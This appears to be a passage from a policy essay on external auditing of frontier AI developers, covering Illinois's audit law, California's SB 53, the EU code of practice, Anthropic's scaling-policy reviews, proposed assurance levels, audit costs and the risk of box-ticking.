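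The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, a developer of such models that had more than $500m in revenue the previous year must hire an outside auditor annually. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's rules on safety frameworks and disclosure, explains any serious departures from them, and assesses the company's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

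The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer can require the auditor to work on its premises and can limit note-taking. A developer can instead follow a federal law or standard that the state recognises, but only if it requires equivalent audits.

The Act includes some of the protections that worked for pollution auditors in Gujarat but leaves out others. The developer can't make the fee depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, and nobody has to repeat a sample of the auditor's checks. Even Gujarat's old system limited how many years an auditor could serve the same company, but the Act doesn't. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a firm like Accenture could audit Anthropic while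 helping clients use Anthropic's models.

The protection for whistleblowers has a similar gap. The Act protects staff who manage safety risks when they report a serious danger or a violation to the state, to federal authorities, or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't list the outside auditor. An employee who went straight to the auditor might need to rely on another law for protection, which is a drawback given OpenAI's dispute with three researchers over their contacts with outsiders.

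### California, Europe and the White House accord

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1m each time it violates its framework, but that it's legally unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for California's requirements, so breaking a promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy might not violate the framework the law covers.

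Fining companies for breaking their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A company takes on a legal risk if it promises an outside review before every release, but almost none if it says it "may" seek one. Illinois has the same problem, because a developer there can also be fined for failing to follow its own framework. A legislature could avoid this by making outside reviews mandatory.

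The European Union's code of practice requires outside assessments, with some exemptions. Signing is optional, but companies face some pressure to sign because it gives them a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator could become important, because there are few evaluators and a company that asks late in its launch schedule is less likely to find one available.

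The White House accord is not legally binding, but a company that broke it by launching a model without outside evaluation could be embarrassed if outsiders found out.

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". Neither an Illinois auditor nor an outside reviewer under Anthropic's policy has the power to hold a model back. They can only report what they found and hope that someone with that power acts.

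### Following the policy and getting the right answer

An audit can confirm that a company kept its promises without showing that its test results are correct. Anthropic's record illustrates the difference. In October 2024 Anthropic listed the ways it had fallen short of the first version of its policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or make several attempts.

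Anyone could have found the delay by checking the dates, and Anthropic said the delay had improved the tests. The missing techniques matter more because leaving them out could have made the model look less capable than it was, and finding that kind of gap takes someone who knows how to test a model. Anthropic considered the risk low in both cases.

Anthropic separates the two kinds of check. About once a year, it hires an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so a clean result is not evidence that Anthropic is right that a model is safe. The outside review of a risk report is a methodological review, meant to judge the reasoning and evidence.

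The Illinois audit is mainly a compliance check too. Suppose a developer promises to test every model's hacking ability. It uses a faulty harness that keeps deleting the model's notes, gets a low score and honestly publishes it. The developer has kept its promise, and the Act doesn't penalise reasonable statements made in good faith. The auditor could notice the fault, but the Act doesn't require the auditor to rerun the test, so the developer could easily get a clean report.

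Compliance checks are still useful. When Steven Adler suspected that OpenAI hadn't tested customised versions of its models as promised, nobody outside the company could check whether he was right. A compliance auditor could have settled the question by asking for the results. An auditor could also check whether a second report reached the chief executive before the release decision.

### Four levels of assurance

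Readers of an audit need to know how much the auditor could see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear.

At the first level, an audit of one system takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors can use several versions of the model, read its written reasoning and switch off some safeguards, but they see few internal documents and mostly believe what the company tells them. They might report that in three weeks of testing they found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. This is evidence that the danger isn't obvious, but the model could still have an ability that more skilled testers would bring out, or the company could be hiding something.

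An audit at the second level takes months. Auditors get partial access to the model's inner workings, samples of training and test logs, and interviews with staff in several departments. They rerun some of the company's tests and check that the model on sale is the one they examined. A reader can reasonably conclude that the company did the tests it described and didn't pick only the flattering ones. But the auditors still assume that the parts they sampled are typical and that the company isn't deceiving them. The second level is the lowest that would include a proper external second report on the company's own results.

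An audit at the third level would last for years. Auditors could inspect any model, decision or process, and someone other than the company would pay them. They should catch most attempts at concealment, including large training runs that the company didn't disclose. The fourth level is for readers who assume the company will cheat if it can, such as a rival government checking a treaty. Several separate teams would make surprise inspections and verify the computing hardware. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought neither level was feasible yet, and hoped the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

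Some reviews don't fit these levels. METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report relied only on the report, which is less access than even a first-level auditor has. METR's 11-week study of Anthropic's research speed used staff interviews and data on unreleased models, which is closer to the second level, but it examined one question rather than the whole company.

The disclosures in OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluations are instead about individual tests. A reader would want both kinds of information, because an auditor with excellent access can still run a poor test.

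### Cost, weak standards and box-ticking

One objection to audits is their cost. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that a first-level audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level one $1m or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. A developer that bought a first-level audit for each of ten releases would spend $3m to $6m, or about 1% of revenue for a company with $500m, the minimum revenue for the Illinois audit. A large developer can afford this, but it could be a serious burden for a small one, which is a good reason for the minimum.

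Delaying a release usually costs much more than the auditor's fee. In the earlier example, a ten-day delay cost $50m, so starting the audit early would save far more than finding a cheaper auditor. The Illinois audit avoids this cost because no release has to wait for it, but it also can't stop a bad release.

The Illinois fines are small by comparison. A first fine of up to $1m is about the price of a second-level audit, so a company that cared only about money might see little difference between paying for the audit and skipping it. A second violation could cost $3m, which makes skipping the audit a worse choice financially if the state enforces the law every time.

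Critics can also argue that it is too early to make audits compulsory. The Illinois law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but these barely exist for AI safety. Anthropic describes its outside reviews as an experiment because there are no well-established organisations or procedures for them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* estimates that the 2028 start date leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

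This objection is much stronger for checks of test results than for compliance audits. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company that copied the best existing promise on every criterion would score 75% for governance, which includes audits and oversight, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk. They suggest that companies could borrow good governance practices from banking and nuclear power but may need new methods for measuring AI risk. If so, compliance audits can start now, while researchers work out how to check test results. Brundage and colleagues also want an accreditation scheme for auditors and a body that inspects auditors' work, like the one for auditors of American public companies.

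The most serious worry is that auditors will mostly collect signatures and AI audits will become a ritual, like the double checks at the Sydney children's hospital, which nurses almost never did independently. The law firm Cooley (2026) thinks the Illinois law may begin a new phase of regulation based on outside verification as well as disclosure, but an auditor who only confirms that documents exist would verify very little.

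Dropping the promises would not solve this problem. But *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by the AI policy research institute GovAI, argues that a company should be honest about its limits rather than keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use Anthropic's changes as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

Other safeguards work better against box-ticking. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures rather than just confirm the company's, and want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which can happen within weeks. Illinois requires the lead auditor to sign the report and describe the methods and information behind it, so a careful reader can at least spot a superficial audit. The state could go further by copying Gujarat and sending a second auditor unannounced to repeat a random sample of the first one's checks.
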